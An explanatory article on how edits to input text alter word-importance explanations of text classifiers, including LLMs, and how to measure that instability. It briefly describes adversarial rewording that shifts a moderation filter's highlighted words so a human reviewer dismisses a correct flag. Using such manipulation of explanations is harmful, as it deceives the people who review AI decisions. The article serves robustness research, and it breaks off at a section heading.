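# How typos, paraphrases and adversarial edits change the explanations and rules drawn from text classifiers

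## What the explanations and rules of a text classifier claim

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and systems that route customer tickets, sort news by topic or screen posts for abuse. A large language model (LLM) that a developer prompts to answer "harmful" or "harmless" is also a text classifier. Most of these models are too large for anyone to follow their arithmetic, so people who must act on a label, or answer for it, often want an explanation, such as a list of the words that mattered, a short if-then rule or a few sentences of reasons. A typo or a rewording can change that explanation while the label stays the same. How much this matters depends on what the explanation claims.

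In an invented example, a customer writes to an online shop, "Refund my order, it was late and your support was rude." The message has five content words (refund, order, late, support, rude). A classifier that chooses between "complaint", "question" and "praise" labels it "complaint" with probability 0.94. Five kinds of explanation are in common use, and each is a different claim about this decision.

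| Kind | Example for the message | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | refund 0.24, rude 0.21, late 0.15 | Each word had this much influence on the decision |
| Rationale | "late and your support was rude" | This passage carries the decision |
| Local rule | If refund and rude both appear, then "complaint" | These words are enough to fix the label, whatever else the message contains |
| Global rule set | Refund or rude: "complaint"; thanks: "praise"; otherwise "question" | The classifier behaves like this list on texts in general |
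| Text written by a model | "The customer is unhappy about delivery and service." | These were the reasons |

### From a text to a label

Encoder models such as BERT turn the whole text into a vector. Developers add a small output layer, called the classifier head, and train the model further on labelled examples. The head computes one raw score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Decoder models, such as GPT or Llama, are the LLMs that write text. A developer normally gives a decoder a prompt that lists the permitted labels and takes its next words as the answer. The system in *Koa-decision* (2026) has no separate head and outputs its decision as a single token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit.

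Encoders remain in use partly because they are cheap. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared them with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, on four standard datasets. The encoders matched and often beat the LLMs, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency.

For explanations, the main difference between encoders and LLMs is access to probabilities. An encoder gives a probability for every label. Valdes Gonzalez notes that LLM services typically return only the label, or a likelihood that can't be compared across providers and versions. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) handle decoders with available token probabilities by keeping the prompt fixed, taking the probabilities of the label words and rescaling them to sum to one.

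### Scores for single words

An attribution score means little apart from the procedure behind it. The simplest procedure is leave-one-out occlusion: delete one word, run the classifier again, and record how far the probability of the original label falls. Zhang and colleagues write it as

Imp(wᵢ) = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without wᵢ),

where x is the text, wᵢ its i-th word and ŷ the label of the full text. A text of n words takes n + 1 queries. With invented probabilities, the five content words of the message come out as follows.

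| Word deleted | P("complaint") without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| rude | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| late | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| support | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| order | 0.95 | −0.01 |

Refund ranks first, but only 0.03 ahead of rude, so one typo could swap the two. The negative score for order means that the classifier's confidence rises slightly when the word is removed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used negative scores to find words that confuse a model. In a favourable film review that began "skip work to see it", the word skip scored −0.83. If the shop's classifier returned only labels, the label would be "complaint" in all five rows and every score would be zero.

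LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes thousands of copies of the text, each with a random set of words deleted. It queries the classifier on each copy and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. LIME weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how fast the weight decays, so closer copies count for more. The fit minimises the weighted squared error, with a cap on the number of words in the explanation. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution, and they describe the classifier only near this one text.

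Because the copies are random, two runs on the same unedited text can give different scores, which is called re-run variation. The result also depends on the number of copies. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied that number between 1,000 and 7,000. On film reviews, the explanations had an average similarity of 71.5% to those from the default of 5,000 copies, even though the text was unedited.

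SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its scores from game theory. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the words to an empty text:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and f is the classifier's output when only the given words are present. Suppose that only late and rude can go missing from the message, and that the probability of "complaint" without both is 0.50. Adding late first raises it by 0.23 (from 0.50 to 0.73), and adding late second raises it by 0.15 (from 0.79 to 0.94), so late scores 0.19. The same sum gives rude 0.25. Together they make 0.44, exactly the rise from 0.50 to 0.94. The leave-one-out scores of the two words add up to only 0.36, because each word partly covers for the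 other when only one is missing.

A five-word text has 32 subsets of words and a fifty-word text has about 10¹⁵, so in practice SHAP estimates the Shapley values. SHAP treats an absent word as unknown and averages over what might have stood there, whereas occlusion deletes the word. Kernel SHAP runs a weighted regression much like LIME's, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values. LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, which does not guarantee that its coefficients are Shapley values.

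Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one nudges a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. On its own it can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat: on the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input caused the whole climb. Their method therefore starts from a neutral baseline x′, for text usually an embedding of zeros, and accumulates gradients along the straight line to the real input x:

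IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the classifier's output for the label, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the real text x. An embedding has many dimensions, and *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) sums over them to get one score per word. The word scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). If the zero baseline gave "complaint" a probability of 0.34, the scores for the whole message would sum to 0.60.

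Many models already compute attention weights, so using them as explanations takes no extra computation. An attention layer gives each word a raw score eᵢ, converts it to αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), and mixes the word representations in those proportions. The weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a word as evidence against the label. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights track importance, and an attention map by itself is weak evidence of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this experiment treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention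 Interpretable?*, altered the weights of trained text classifiers and concluded that attention predicts importance noisily and is no "fail-safe indicator". Most of this debate concerned small recurrent networks, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, so its conclusions may not fully apply to current models.

### Passages, rules and written reasons

A rationale in the narrow sense is a passage selected from the input. Li and colleagues describe an early design in which a separate model extracts a subset of the text that leads to a similar decision. One can check whether it does by giving the classifier only that subset.

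The literature also uses "rationale" for text that a model writes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts these rationales by whether the model writes them before choosing the label, after choosing it, or together with it. Chain-of-thought, in which an LLM writes out steps before its answer, is an example of the first kind. Written rationales can include information that the input does not contain. They are also harder to test, because a tester cannot delete a sentence that is not in the input.

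A local rule states a condition that is sufficient for a label. The best-known kind is the anchor, a set of words from the text that is nearly always enough to keep the label the same. An anchor's precision is the probability that the label stays the same when those words are kept and the others are removed at random; the default threshold is 95%. Its coverage is the share of texts to which the rule applies. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) shows how anchors differ from importance scores, using a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to all three, while the anchor was "good" alone. A simpler classifier that responds only to "good" had the same anchor. Both explanations of the first classifier are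 correct, because "good" is enough for a positive label and the other two words also have influence. But a reader who takes an anchor for a list of important words will miss "not" and "bad".

A global rule set is a list of rules that summarises the classifier over many texts. Because it is a claim about the classifier's general behaviour, it should be judged by how often it fails, and a single message on which it fails counts little against it.

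### Four properties to keep apart

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone edits the text slightly. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what drove the classifier's decision. Fidelity is the share of texts on which a rule set gives the same label as the classifier. A rule set that agrees with the classifier on 870 of 1,000 texts has a fidelity of 87%. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

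The literature uses these terms more loosely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) uses both faithfulness and fidelity for how well an explanation captures the model's behaviour, and Ribeiro and colleagues refer to the "local fidelity" of LIME's word scores. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) ties fidelity to explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as rule lists and decision trees. The narrower sense is more useful because a rule set can match every label the classifier assigns but arrive at those labels differently.

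Jacovi and Goldberg also illustrate how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the classifier works. Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. The usual alternatives, which Sun reviews, are comprehensiveness (deleting the highlighted words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls) and sufficiency (keeping only those words and checking whether the prediction stays the same). Both test the model on incomplete text unlike anything in its training data, so their evidence is also indirect.

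An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. An explainer that always highlights the longest word picks "support" in the shop message. It still picks that word if the customer types "suppotr" or "rued", because swapping letters doesn't change a word's length. The explainer is perfectly stable under such typos, but it is wrong, because deleting "support" lowers the probability by only 0.03, while deleting "refund" lowers it by 0.24. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) points out that the explanation least sensitive to changes in the input is one that is the same for every input. Choosing an explainer on stability alone would therefore lead to something of that sort.

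An unstable explanation is not necessarily wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the research assumes a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, an explainer that gives different explanations for near-identical texts with the same label is unfaithful. But the assumption can fail. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root, sending inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches. After the root, the two decisions may depend on entirely different features, in which case a correct explainer must give different reasons. A shop classifier might likewise rely on "refund" when the customer spells it correctly and on "rude" when it is misspelled. A typo in "refund" would then change the true explanation but not the label.

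Whether people want to see such changes depends on their purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, suggest that someone debugging a model needs an exact trace, including erratic influences, while someone trying to learn about the model's subject matter needs the stable ones.

### Who needs stable explanations

The most common threat to an explanation is ordinary user noise, such as typos, dropped words and rephrasing. Zhang and colleagues have in mind finance and personnel systems, where an interface highlights one or a few words as the reason for a decision. If two customers send a shop the same complaint and one misspells "late", staff may see different reasons for the same label and have trouble defending either.

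An outsider may also edit a text on purpose. Suppose a moderation filter flags a post and a human reviewer checks the highlighted words before confirming the flag. An author who cannot avoid the flag can reword the post until harmless words are highlighted, hoping the reviewer will dismiss the flag as a mistake. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, warned that such attacks might be especially hard to detect because the label does not change.

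An auditor has a different problem, because she wants to use some explanations to draw a conclusion about texts she has not seen. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to header words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. In this case the training counts supported the explanation. An auditor without access to the training data has only the explanations, and if they change with every small rewording, she cannot generalise from them even to a reworded version of the same message.

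### From images to text

Researchers first demonstrated fragile explanations on tables and images. In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near an input for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the input. For one photograph of a dog, they found a near-identical copy whose class probability moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307 while the map of important pixels changed markedly. In a 2019 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues limited the change to each pixel, required the label to stay the same, and changed the explanation as much as possible on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 photographs. Both approaches need inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Text is discrete, so no word lies a hundredth of the way from "late" to "delayed", and a small step in embedding space usually lands on a point that corresponds to no word. Swapping a single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence,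 and the explanations before and after the swap no longer cover the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote in 2020 that robustness measures were difficult to apply to language for this reason. Ivankay and colleagues, and later Burger and colleagues, instead replaced whole words with near-synonyms and limited how many words could change.

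## Choosing the edits and measuring the change

To test whether a word-importance explanation is stable, a tester explains the classifier's label for a text, edits the text, explains the label again and compares the two explanations. She usually keeps only label-preserving edits, which leave the classifier's label unchanged. The result depends heavily on the edits and comparison formula she chooses. It also depends on how much the explainer's output varies between runs on the same text.

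### Edits, from one letter to the whole text

The table applies the usual kinds of edit to the shop message, "Refund my order, it was late and your support was rude."

| Level | Edit | Edited message (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Swap two neighbouring letters | Refund my order, it was alte and your support was rude. |
| Character | Delete a letter | Refund my order, it was late and your suport was rude. |
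| Word | Replace with a synonym | Refund my order, it was delayed and your support was rude. |
| Word | Delete a word | Refund my order, it was late and support was rude. |
| Word | Reorder nearby words | Refund order my, it was late and your support was rude. |
| Whole text | Back-translation | Refund my order, it came late and your support was unfriendly. |
| Whole text | LLM paraphrase | My order arrived late and your staff were rude, so I want my money back. |

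Zhang and colleagues use every kind of edit except the LLM paraphrase. For back-translation, they translate the English text into German and back. They set the severity of their other edits, meaning the share of characters or words to change, at 5, 10 or 20%. With decoder models, they edit only the message, not the prompt.

The same severity can change texts by very different amounts. The shop message has 55 characters and 11 words. At 20%, a character edit affects 11 positions, about one per word, and few customers make that many typos. At 5%, a word edit should change 0.55 words, which the formula of Zhang and colleagues rounds down to zero. Unless their code sets a minimum of one edit, which they do not mention, every text under 20 words is left unedited at that setting and counts as stable. It is safer to record how many words each edit actually changed and to group the results by that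 number, as Ivankay and colleagues do.

Whole-text rewrites have no severity setting, so the tester has to measure the size of the edit afterwards. A translation system may return a short sentence unchanged or rewrite it completely. An LLM asked for a light rewording may drop the word that the explanation ranked first, as the paraphrase in the table drops "refund".

### Filters and their failures

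Replacing a word with a synonym often changes what a message means, while a typo rarely does, so researchers apply several filters to each candidate word. Ivankay and colleagues take the 15 nearest words in a synonym embedding, a set of word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They keep a candidate only if it is the same part of speech and leaves the label unchanged, and they stop once the share of replaced words reaches a cap. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds a sentence encoder, which turns a whole text into one vector, and rejects an edit if the vectors before and after are too far apart. Many researchers also report perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability.

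Even together, these filters let through edits that change the meaning. In one test by Ivankay and colleagues, their method replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", a different politician, in a news item that begins "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location". The classifier still labelled the item "World", with probability 0.97 instead of 0.99, but the correlation between the word scores before and after the edit was −0.07. In a film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage", and the correlation was 0.18. Such slips also appeared among the method's most frequent replacements, where "movie" usually became "cinematographic", "great" became "whopping" and "reuters" became "goldman".

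The word "clinton" passed the checks because both words are surnames of American politicians, so they have the same part of speech and appear in similar sentences. The item is still world news, so its label is still correct.

Some of the same researchers later hid a word and used a language model to propose replacements that fit the gap (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*). The older method had changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key", while the new one produced "hit the delete key". But a word that fits the gap may still change the facts. In a sports item about the Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger, the new method changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which pits him against his own team. The sentence encoder gave that edit a similarity of 0.97, and gave 0.9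 to the older method's version, which began "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave". Replacing a few words barely changes the vector for a whole paragraph, so a similarity above 0.9 is weak evidence that the meaning survived.

Perplexity rises when wording is clumsy. Sinha and colleagues found that the edits they selected against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, raised it from 131 to about 287 on short film-review sentences and from 76 to about 241 on news items. Perplexity would not flag the quarterback sentence, because that sentence is fluent.

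A cap on the number of edits helps more, because errors accumulate. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, show a patient's description of headaches at several stages of an adversarial attack. Replacing "pain relievers" with "agony relievers" lowered the similarity of the explanations to 60%. Reaching 30% took seven replacements, and the text then included "I ai strived taking over-the-counter agony relievers". Caps also need care with short texts, where a minimum allowance can exceed the percentage limit. In their 2023 study of LIME, Burger and colleagues allowed edits to 10% of the words (20% according to the appendix), but always allowed at least three. Their tweets averaged 11 words, so three edits could change more than a quarter of a typical tweet.

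Someone therefore has to read the edits, and the number depends on how the tester chose them. For random typos at a low rate, a random sample of perhaps a hundred is enough, provided the tester reports what share of them changed the meaning. If a program searched for the edit with the largest effect, a person should read every edit that counts towards the result. Such a search tends to find edits that the filters wrongly let through, because a text about Clinton may well need a different explanation from a text about Rumsfeld. The readers should also judge whether the text's label is still correct. The same-label filter compares only the classifier's two outputs, so it would pass an edit that turned a complaint into praise if the classifier gave both texts the same label.

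### Matching the edited words

Suppose the customer changes "late" to "delayed", and LIME gives the content words these invented scores. (LIME's order before the edit differs a little from the leave-one-out order, as can easily happen with two explainers.)

| Word | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.30 | 1 | 0.21 | 3 |
| late → delayed | 0.22 | 2 | 0.22 | 2 |
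| rude | 0.20 | 3 | 0.27 | 1 |
| support | 0.04 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| order | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |

A program that compares strings treats "late" and "delayed" as unrelated, so it counts only two shared words, "refund" and "rude", in the two top-three lists. Once the tester matches "delayed" to "late", the lists share all three. The count of two includes the customer's own edit as a change in the explanation.

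Leaving out the edited word doesn't solve the problem. In this example, it instead makes the explanation look more stable than it was. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree, is 0.4 for the five matched words but 0.67 for the four words that appear in both texts.

When an edit replaces one word with another, the two can be matched by their position in the text. Typos complicate this because the model may split a misspelt word into several pieces, each with its own score. Sinha and colleagues rejoin the pieces and give the word the piece score furthest from zero. They first tried averaging the scores, but those with opposite signs offset each other.

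Deletion and reordering change the positions of words, so the tester must track where each word ends up. Zhang and colleagues define the top word by its position in the text. If their formula is read literally, deleting any word before the top word counts as a change, even though the explanation still highlights the same word. Randomly deleting 20% of the words will also remove the top word in about one case in five. The tester should count those cases separately, since no explainer can highlight a deleted word. After a paraphrase, the words often can't be matched one to one, so the tester can either compare phrases by hand or report results only for the words that survived, along with how many did.

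### Putting a number on the difference

**Flip rate** is the bluntest measure and the easiest to explain to a non-specialist. It is the share of cases in which the top-ranked word changes:

FR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[top(xᵢ) ≠ top(x̃ᵢ)],

where xᵢ is a text, x̃ᵢ its edited version, N the number of pairs, and the bracket counts 1 when the top words differ. Zhang and colleagues chose it because the top word is the most prominent element in common explanation interfaces. They also compute it on only those cases where the label stayed the same. In the example, refund gives way to rude, so the case counts as a flip.

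**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-ranked words that the two explanations have in common. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. Both measures ignore ranking within the lists. Both also need to be compared with chance, because two random rankings of n words share k/n of their top k words on average. Sinha and colleagues compare the top half of each ranking, where chance alone gives an overlap of 0.5. Their overlap of 0.60 for integrated gradients on DistilBERT, with 40 to 50% of the words replaced, is therefore only 0.10 above chance.

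**Pearson's correlation** uses the scores themselves:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of word i before and after the edit and the bars mark averages. In the example r is 0.89. The correlation stays high because the same three words have large scores and the same two have small ones, which hides the change at the top.

**Spearman's correlation** uses only ranks. For n words, it is 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/[n(n² − 1)], where dᵢ is the change in rank of word i. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. "Refund" and "rude" each move two places, so the value is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Sinha and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging, so even unrelated rankings average above zero in their results.

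**Kendall's tau** is the number of word pairs that kept their order minus the number that reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Five words make ten pairs. Three pairs reversed (*refund* and *late*, *refund* and *rude*, *late* and *rude*), so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

Spearman and Kendall charge as much for a swap at the bottom of the list as for the same swap at the top, where a reader would notice it. **Rank-biased overlap** gives more weight to the top. Let A_d be the agreement at depth d, the share of the first d words that the two lists have in common. For lists of k words, the version that Burger, Walter and Le give is

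RBO = A_k pᵏ + (1 − p) Σ_{d=1..k} pᵈ⁻¹ A_d.

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top. The first words in the example are refund and rude, so A₁ = 0. The first two are refund and late against rude and delayed, so A₂ = 1/2. From depth three onwards, the agreement is 1. With p = 0.5,

RBO = 0.03125 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 0.375.

With p = 0.9, the same two rankings score 0.855, so a rank-biased overlap score is hard to interpret unless p is reported with it. In their 2023 study, Burger and colleagues used p = 0.75 for film reviews, which places 90% of the weight on the top five words, and p = 0.32 for tweets, which places 95% on the top two.

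They preferred it to the alternatives because it also accepts lists with different words and different lengths. However, it weights ranks rather than scores, so a swap between two nearly tied words counts as much as one between words with very different scores.

The table shows the results for the example. In the last column, "late" and "delayed" count as different words, and the three correlations cover only the four words that appear in both texts.

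| Measure | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Same top word? | No | No |
| Top-3 overlap | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Jaccard index, all words | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pearson | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Spearman | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.180 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.634 |

These measures compare one edited text with its original. **Maximum sensitivity**, which Yeh and colleagues defined, is about the worst case: the largest change in the explanation that any permitted edit can cause. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues use a version that also takes the size of the edit into account:

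k(s) = max over s̃ of d(A(s̃), A(s)) / d_s(s̃, s).

Here s is the original text, s̃ is an edited version with the same label, and A gives the word scores. The distance between explanations, d, is (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between their word scores. The distance between texts, d_s, can come from a sentence encoder, for instance. When "press the delete key" became "hit the delete key", r was −0.05, so d was 0.525. Dividing this by the text distance of about 0.0175 gives a ratio of 30. For "newspaper the delete key", the ratio was 1.1 because the edit was larger and the explanation changed less.

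Dividing by the size of the edit is sensible, but the ratio then has every weakness of the text distance. If the explanation moves by 0.5, a rise in text similarity from 0.97 to 0.98 raises the ratio from about 17 to 25, and sentence encoders are not accurate to 0.01. The quarterback edit scored 14.9 partly because the encoder measured only a tiny change in the text. Nobody can try every possible edit, so any published maximum is a lower bound on the true one.

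In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) look for the fewest edits that push the similarity of the explanations below a fixed value. In a tweet about dogs, four replacements brought rank-biased overlap down to 26.5%. One of these by itself, "play tennis" to "toy tennis", brought it down to 28.9% and moved "tennis" from seventh place to first. They take such a large effect from a single edit as a sign of serious instability. That would be right if the replacement were a good synonym, but "toy tennis" is not English, so a person also needs to check this case.

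### The choice of measure can decide the result

A patient wrote about having "a lot of heartburn" and vomiting a lot. Burger, Walter and Le changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", and "heartburn" stayed at the top of LIME's explanation. They compared the explanations from before and after the edits using nine measures and got values from 0.10 to 0.90.

Differences of this size also appear in the results of whole studies. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) analysed attacks on LIME's explanations of a DistilBERT classifier, with 50 attacks for each combination of similarity measure and threshold. An attack succeeded if it lowered the explanations' similarity below the threshold. The table gives the success rates on descriptions of medical symptoms. The last column shows the rates after they gave partial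 credit for replacing a word with a similar one.

| Measure | Threshold 40% | Threshold 60% | 60%, with credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spearman's footrule | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Jaccard index | 52% | 100% | 18% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 4% | 30% | 26% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0% | 28% | 10% |

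Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moved. At a threshold of 60%, LIME fails on every text or on about a quarter of them, depending on the measure. Giving credit for synonyms has roughly the same effect as matching. If "late" and "delayed" had a similarity of 0.8, the Jaccard index in the running example would rise from 4/6 to 4.8/6. This credit removed most of the apparent instability under Jaccard and the footrule, and Burger and colleagues conclude that earlier results based on such measures deserve suspicion.

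The correction may go too far. It measures similarity with word embeddings, in which even unrelated words usually have some similarity, so a poor synonym also counts as partly similar. The corrected scores also come from attacks that had succeeded under the uncorrected measures, and a search aimed at the corrected measure might find stronger attacks.

The papers describe the measure in the "Kendall" row as counting reversed pairs, but their formula counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words. If the last word in a list of 20 moves to the front, every position holds a different word, so the formula gives a similarity of zero. Kendall's tau is 0.8, because only 19 of the 190 pairs are reversed. The papers found Kendall's measure useless for this purpose, but they used this formula and did not test standard Kendall's tau.

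In the row for p = 0.5, half the weight rests on the first word. If the top word changes, rank-biased overlap can't exceed 0.5. If it stays, the overlap can't fall below about 0.69 for lists of ordinary length, because that word adds to the agreement at every depth. No result can therefore land between 50 and 60%, and the success rates at those two thresholds are identical (24% on symptoms and 40% on tweets). With p = 0.5 and a threshold of 60%, the success rate simply measures how often the top word changes.

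Before looking at the results, a tester should therefore choose a measure that suits what people will see. If an interface highlights one word, the flip rate is enough. If it lists five, top-5 overlap with matched words is easy to interpret, and rank-biased overlap also accounts for their order. If it shades every word, a correlation over all the scores is more suitable.

### How much changes when nobody edits anything

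A tester who ignores LIME's re-run variation will blame the edit for differences that would have appeared anyway.

The main evidence for text comes from the 2023 study by Burger and colleagues, who changed the number of copies LIME uses from the default of 5,000. They tested three kinds of unedited text with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers.

| Texts | Average length | Average similarity to the default explanation | Loss |
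|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 words | 82% | 18% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 words | 84% | 16% |
| Film reviews | 230 words | 71.5% | 28.5% |

Explanations were least stable for the longest texts, because LIME has to estimate a score for every different word, and a long text has more of them for the same number of copies. On film reviews, explanations were especially erratic below 4,000 copies. Rerunning LIME on unedited film reviews pushed 17 to 18% of the top five words out of the top five.

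Sinha and colleagues had used 500 copies, about two for each word of a typical film review. Burger and colleagues conclude that this greatly overstated LIME's instability. Their criticism is sound for the absolute numbers, but it does not apply to the results for integrated gradients, which involves no random sampling. Sinha and colleagues also compared their chosen edits with random ones, which holds part of the noise constant. With up to 10% of the words replaced, the average Spearman correlation for LIME on DistilBERT was 0.64 for chosen edits and 0.79 for random ones.

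Even this gap may be inflated, because a search that tries many candidate edits and keeps the one with the largest measured change will favour edits whose explanations changed more by chance. Explaining the winning edit again with new random seeds and reporting only the new figures corrects this, and takes little extra computation.

The baseline must use the tester's own settings. Burger and colleagues varied the number of copies, so their percentages combine the effects of that number and of chance. A tester who always uses 5,000 copies should explain each unedited text several times at 5,000 and compare the runs. If the top word differs between two runs in 20% of cases, and between the original and the edited text in 32%, the edits account for about 12 percentage points. Burger, Walter and Le warn that a similarity near 70% is within LIME's own variation for some datasets, so a tester who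 set the threshold that high would count noise as success.

Repeated runs also show which parts of a ranking are worth comparing. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run an explainer 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They measure the separation between two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An explanation is k-stable if every pair among its top k features is separated by at least a chosen amount. For the shop message, one would check whether the scores for "refund" and "late" overlap over 50 runs on the unedited text. If they do, the explanation has no reliable top word, and a flip after an edit is weak evidence of the edit's effect. In tests on four tables of data, such as medical records, SHAP's rankings were generally more reliable than LIME's. A text has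 many more features than such a table, many of them with scores near zero, so the reliable part of its ranking may well be a small fraction.

Leave-one-out occlusion has no random component of its own, so it returns the same scores every time if the classifier is fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept the scores repeatable for LLMs by turning off random sampling of the output. A commercial LLM service may still return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so it is worth sending a few texts twice to check.

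### Confidence intervals for a flip rate

A flip rate from a sample of texts is an estimate. For N independent cases, an approximate 95% interval is

FR ± 1.96 × √[FR(1 − FR)/N].

With 60 flips in 200 texts, the rate is 30% and the interval runs from about 24 to 36%. The formula is unreliable when flips are very rare. If none of 200 texts flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is approximately 3 divided by N.

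Zhang and colleagues used the bootstrap to find an interval for the flip rate without a formula. They drew pairs of original and edited texts at random from their sample, with replacement, until they had a new sample of the same size, and computed its flip rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For BERT on film reviews, the flip rate was 59.0%, with an interval of 57.4% to 60.7%.

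That interval is almost certainly too narrow. The formula treats the 3,600 cases as independent, but they came from 200 reviews, each edited in 18 ways. A review whose top two words are nearly tied may flip under most of its edits, while one with a single dominant word may hardly ever flip. If all 18 edits of each review gave the same result, the study would contain only 200 independent cases, and the interval would run from about 52 to 66%. The correct width lies between these extremes. To estimate it, the tester should resample whole reviews in the bootstrap, keeping all 18 versions of each together.

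Large differences remain after this correction. The LLM Qwen 7B had a flip rate of 16.8% on the same reviews, and even its widest interval, about 12 to 22%, is far below BERT's. The larger Llama 70B had a rate of 11.5%, and its widest interval, about 7 to 16%, overlaps with Qwen's. The two models may differ in stability despite this overlap. Because both classified the same edited reviews, the tester can check by computing the difference between their flip rates in every bootstrap sample and seeing whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

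## What ordinary typos and paraphrases do to word-importance explanations

Most edits that reach a text classifier are accidents, such as typos and rewordings. Zhang and colleagues at Workday ran the broadest test of such edits, published in the ACL industry track in July 2026. The word ranked most important changed in nearly half the cases for two encoders and in about one case in eight for four decoders. Decoders may well be more stable, but the size of the gap depends on several doubtful features of the study.

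### Six models and 64,800 cases

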